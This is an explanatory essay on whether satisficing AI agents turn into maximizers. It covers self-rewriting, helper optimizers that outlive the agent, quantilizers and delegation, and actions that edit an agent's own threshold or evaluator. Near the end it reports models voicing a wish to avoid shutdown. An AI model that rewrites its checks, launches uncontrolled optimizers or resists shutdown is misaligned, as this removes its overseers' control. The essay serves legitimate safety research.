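| Expected utility if it stays a satisficer | Expected utility if it becomes a maximizer | What the bar allows |
|---|---|---|
| Below the bar | Below the bar | Neither |
| Below the bar | At or above the bar | The switch, but not staying |
| At or above the bar | At or above the bar | Both |

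Sally is in the second case. The third case is probably the most common for an agent with a modest goal and a workable plan. In that case, the argument shows only that becoming a maximizer is acceptable.

A commenter asked why a satisficer that expected to do well enough wouldn't stay as it is. The reply was that becoming a maximizer meets the target, while staying the same might not, since an agent content to stay the same forever would never get anything done. This overlooks that an agent can carry out a plan without changing its code. If that plan meets the target, the agent doesn't need to rewrite itself.

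In the third case, the argument depends on the rewrite being easy and on the agent favoring easy plans. Both are plausible for a program with a few lines of explicit decision code. A large neural network has no single line of code that sets how hard it optimizes, so a rewrite might mean retraining. But a language-model agent could optimize harder without changing its own weights, by writing a short script that samples a model a thousand times and keeps the top-scored answer.

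### Reflective consistency and stability

An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve building another agent that decides as it does. Reflective stability is a stronger property. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice of how to build a successor or change its own code, it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect.

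An agent that maximizes paperclips is stable in its goal, because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. A satisficer would approve a satisficing successor that it expects to clear the bar, and would also approve a maximizing one. Yudkowsky therefore classes satisficers as consistent but not stable. (Stability isn't a virtue in itself. A stable agent with a bad goal will keep it.)

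In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong (2017) disagrees that satisficers are reflectively consistent, because some situations make them prefer to become maximizers. Whether a satisficer is consistent depends on how high its bar is compared with what a satisficer can achieve. If a satisficing successor would clear the bar, the satisficer approves it. Sally expects a satisficing successor to get 8.5, which is below her bar, so she rejects it.

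### Helpers that keep running

A satisficer that can't edit its own code may still be able to build a maximizer. One commenter on the 2011 post, who had written about the problem in 2009, thought this was the more serious danger. Building a helper that gathers as many resources as it can is often a simple and effective way to reach a target. The satisficer then reaches its target and stops, but the helper may carry on with no one in charge of it.

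The commenter preferred an agent that maximizes until it meets some condition and then stops. But stopping the agent doesn't stop a machine it has already built unless the designer connects the two. The machine doesn't have to be a maximizer either. Another commenter gave the example of a self-copying paperclip machine, which could be extremely dangerous even if it optimized poorly.

*Mild optimization* describes a more gradual version of the same problem. Building a thermostat adds a little optimization to the world, because the thermostat pushes part of its environment toward one temperature. At many steps in its reasoning, an agent can also take either the top-ranked option or any highly ranked one, and taking the top one may be just as easy. The optimization can therefore grow without the agent rewriting itself or building a separate agent. The article concludes that a satisficer is sure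 to stay mild only if it does all its thinking locally with fixed, known algorithms and never sets up anything in its environment more complicated than a pocket calculator.

That condition would rule out most useful software agents. The article's other suggestion is to count the optimizing power of anything an agent creates against the agent itself. Under that rule, an agent could not build a second AI that optimizes hard, but it might be allowed to build one that optimizes mildly. This requires a measure of optimizing power, and the article treats the problem as unsolved. In the comments on his 2011 post, Armstrong also thought it very tricky to program an agent never to become or release "a maximiser or something similar".

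### A satisficer with an upper limit

An agent has a reason not to become a maximizer if too much utility is as bad as too little. A commenter on the 2011 post suggested such an agent, which wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11. Becoming a paperclip maximizer would push that number out of the range.

In 2017, Armstrong worked out a design of this kind, the "doubly bounded satisficer", which aims to keep the expected value of U between a lower and an upper limit. In a world without uncertainty, this agent could still turn itself into a maximizer of a different utility function that equals 1 when U is within those limits and 0 otherwise. In his example with uncertainty, the agent sees two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and picks one to be the value of U.

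| Narrow range around | A policy that meets it |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | Pick either number at random |
| 25/48 | Take the higher number if both are above 1/2, otherwise pick at random |
| 2/3 | Always take the higher number |

(The post gives 19/48 for the middle policy because it puts the average of the higher number, when both are above 1/2, at 1/3. That average is 5/6, which makes the total 25/48.)

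No natural utility function leads a maximizer to the middle policy. But the agent can also meet the range by taking the higher number with probability 1/8 and picking at random otherwise, which gives an average of 1/2 + (1/8) × (2/3 − 1/2) = 25/48. Armstrong calls this the design's main failure. The upper limit rules out always following the most extreme plan, but allows a lottery between that plan and a useless one.

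His other 2017 post describes an agent that no maximizer could imitate. Three actions set U to 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, and the agent picks one of the other two, aiming for an expected U between 4 and 6. A maximizer of any utility function ranks the three actions and takes the highest-ranked one available. Always taking the highest U available averages 8.3, and always taking the lowest averages 1.7. The other four rankings average 3.3 or 6.7, so all six miss the range. An agent that prefers 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 0 averages exactly 5.

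This agent doesn't become a maximizer, but it may still rewrite itself. If the actions were worth 0, 4 and 11 and chance removed the 11, the agent couldn't get its expectation above 4, which is outside the range. It would do better to rewrite itself before the draw, for the same reason as Sally. In the comments, Armstrong called the design highly unstable and said that it would usually turn itself into something else very fast. The agent may also prefer to avoid new information, which could move its expectation out of the range.

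### Quantilizers and delegation

Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a proposal distribution. MIRI claimed that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the proposal distribution gives a very low probability to handing a decision to a maximizer, the quantilizer will avoid doing so, even when the maximizer would get a higher score.

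"Avoid" here means "rarely do". Under Taylor's bound, delegation can still be up to 1/q times as common as in the proposal distribution. Small risks add up over many decisions, and a single delegation may be enough to undo the protection if the maximizer keeps running.

The protection weakens as optimizers become normal tools, even if neither q nor the evaluator changes. A model of a careful office worker in 2011 would almost never propose building an optimizer, but a model that has learned from today's software engineers would routinely propose parameter searches, automatic schedulers and training runs.

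A quantilizer might also want to stop being one. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* starts from the standard objection to any agent that chooses at random. If an agent picks with equal probability among actions it values at 10, 9 and 8, it gets 9 on average, but it could get 10 by rewriting itself to always take the first. An ordinary utility maximizer chooses at random only among options that tie for best.

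According to the post, the objection fails if the agent believes that its scores differ from true value by a small amount ε on average over the proposal distribution, doesn't know where the errors are, and plans for the worst case. In the worst case, all the error falls on the actions the agent favors most, so the value of a choice rule is its expected score minus ε times its largest density ratio.

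With ε equal to 1 point in the cloud-bill example, the two choices come out as follows:

- **Bar at 70.** Accepted plans average 80.15 points and the largest density ratio is 10, so the worst case is 70.15.
- **Always delete the backups.** The score is 95, but the density ratio is 1,000, so the worst case is −905.

This agent would do worse by its own standard if it became a maximizer of the score. The post also proves that an agent of this kind never expects to gain by rewriting itself to pursue something else later, provided that it updates its doubts in a particular way as events unfold. This update is awkward because it depends on what the agent would have done if events had gone differently.

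The result holds only if the agent keeps doubting its score, and doubts it enough. If ε is 0.01 points, the agent would delete the backups, because the worst case of doing so is 85, which beats the bar's 80.05. The proof concerns an idealized agent that works out its best policy exactly, so it is a reason to think stable quantilizers are possible, but it doesn't show that a trained model would behave like one.

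### What this means for a fixed sample-and-check program

A program that samples actions, scores them and returns the first one above a threshold is much simpler than Armstrong's satisficer. It doesn't evaluate whether a maximizer would do better, and it has no target that it would miss by staying as it is, so Sally's reason for switching doesn't apply to it.

A satisficer's code stays fixed only if none of its actions can change it. If the program, the bar and the evaluator are files on the computer where accepted actions run, a sampled action could edit one of them to lower the bar or replace the check with an argmax. If that action passed the current check, the program would carry it out like any other. Keeping these files out of reach is ordinary security work, and much easier than designing an agent with no incentive to change them.

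An action that launches an optimizer is harder to exclude. Suppose one cloud-bill plan in 200 installs a tool that tries a new configuration every hour and keeps the one with the lowest bill. The evaluator scores this plan 85, since a tool that keeps lowering the bill should save more than a single round of changes. The share of ordinary sound savings falls from 9.9% to 9.4%, and everything else stays the same.

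| Rule | Installs the optimizer | Deletes the backups directly |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Bar at 70 | 5% | 1% |
| Best-of-10 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Best-of-100 | 36% | 9.5% |
| Bar at 82 | 83% | 17% |

This table shows a pattern similar to Armstrong's inequality. Maximizers are good at raising the score, so plans that create one tend to score well, and stricter selection picks such plans more often. This happens under either rule, although a fixed threshold of 70 keeps the share of such plans at 5% no matter how many samples the program draws.

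The installed tool runs its own argmax, and the program's bar doesn't apply to it. If one configuration in a thousand deletes the backups, and so gives the lowest bill, the tool has a 51% chance of trying it in a 30-day month. With the bar at 70, 1% of accepted plans delete the backups directly, and about another 2.6% install a tool that deletes them within a month. Taylor's bound still holds, because the harm of an action includes everything it leads to. But an operator who counts only what each plan does on its first day will greatly underestimate the proposal distribution's harm.

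A designer could require anything a plan starts to stop after a fixed time and to run its later choices through the same check. Either rule would have caught this tool, as long as the evaluator detected that the plan installed it.

The proposer may be an agent with goals. The bar limits how far selection moves choices away from the proposal distribution, but not how the proposer arrived at that distribution. If a proposer searches internally for the plan that best serves its own goal and always offers it, the program accepts that plan on the first try whenever it clears the bar. The density ratio is then 1, the same value the operator would see with a harmless proposer and a very lenient bar.

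People disagree about whether current language models are like this. In a February 2026 LessWrong discussion, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, the original poster claimed that current models are satisficers. According to the poster, they finish a task and stop, and don't seem to reason about making success ever more certain. On this view, there is no empirical evidence so far that an agent would become a maximizer to remove its last doubts. The poster also recalled a study by the research group Palisade in which models expressed a wish to avoid shutdown so that they could complete their task, so a model that stops when it finishes won't necessarily let someone else stop it earlier.

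One reply was that models stop mainly because they are limited, for example because their work gets worse as they have to keep track of more text. A model with the same values and better abilities might not stop. Another participant argued that true indifference between two options is rare, since something nearly always tips a mind one way or the other. A satisficer's mildness depends on how it chooses among plans that are good enough, and a slight preference for more, or for greater certainty, would make it choose as a maximizer would every time.

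The discussion offers impressions of how models choose among adequate plans, but no measurements. Researchers could give an agent a task with a clear target that several plans would meet, including some that set up an optimizer or gather more resources than needed. They could then count how often the agent proposes each plan. The counts would also estimate how common delegation to an optimizer is in the proposal distribution, which MIRI's claim about quantilizers depends on.
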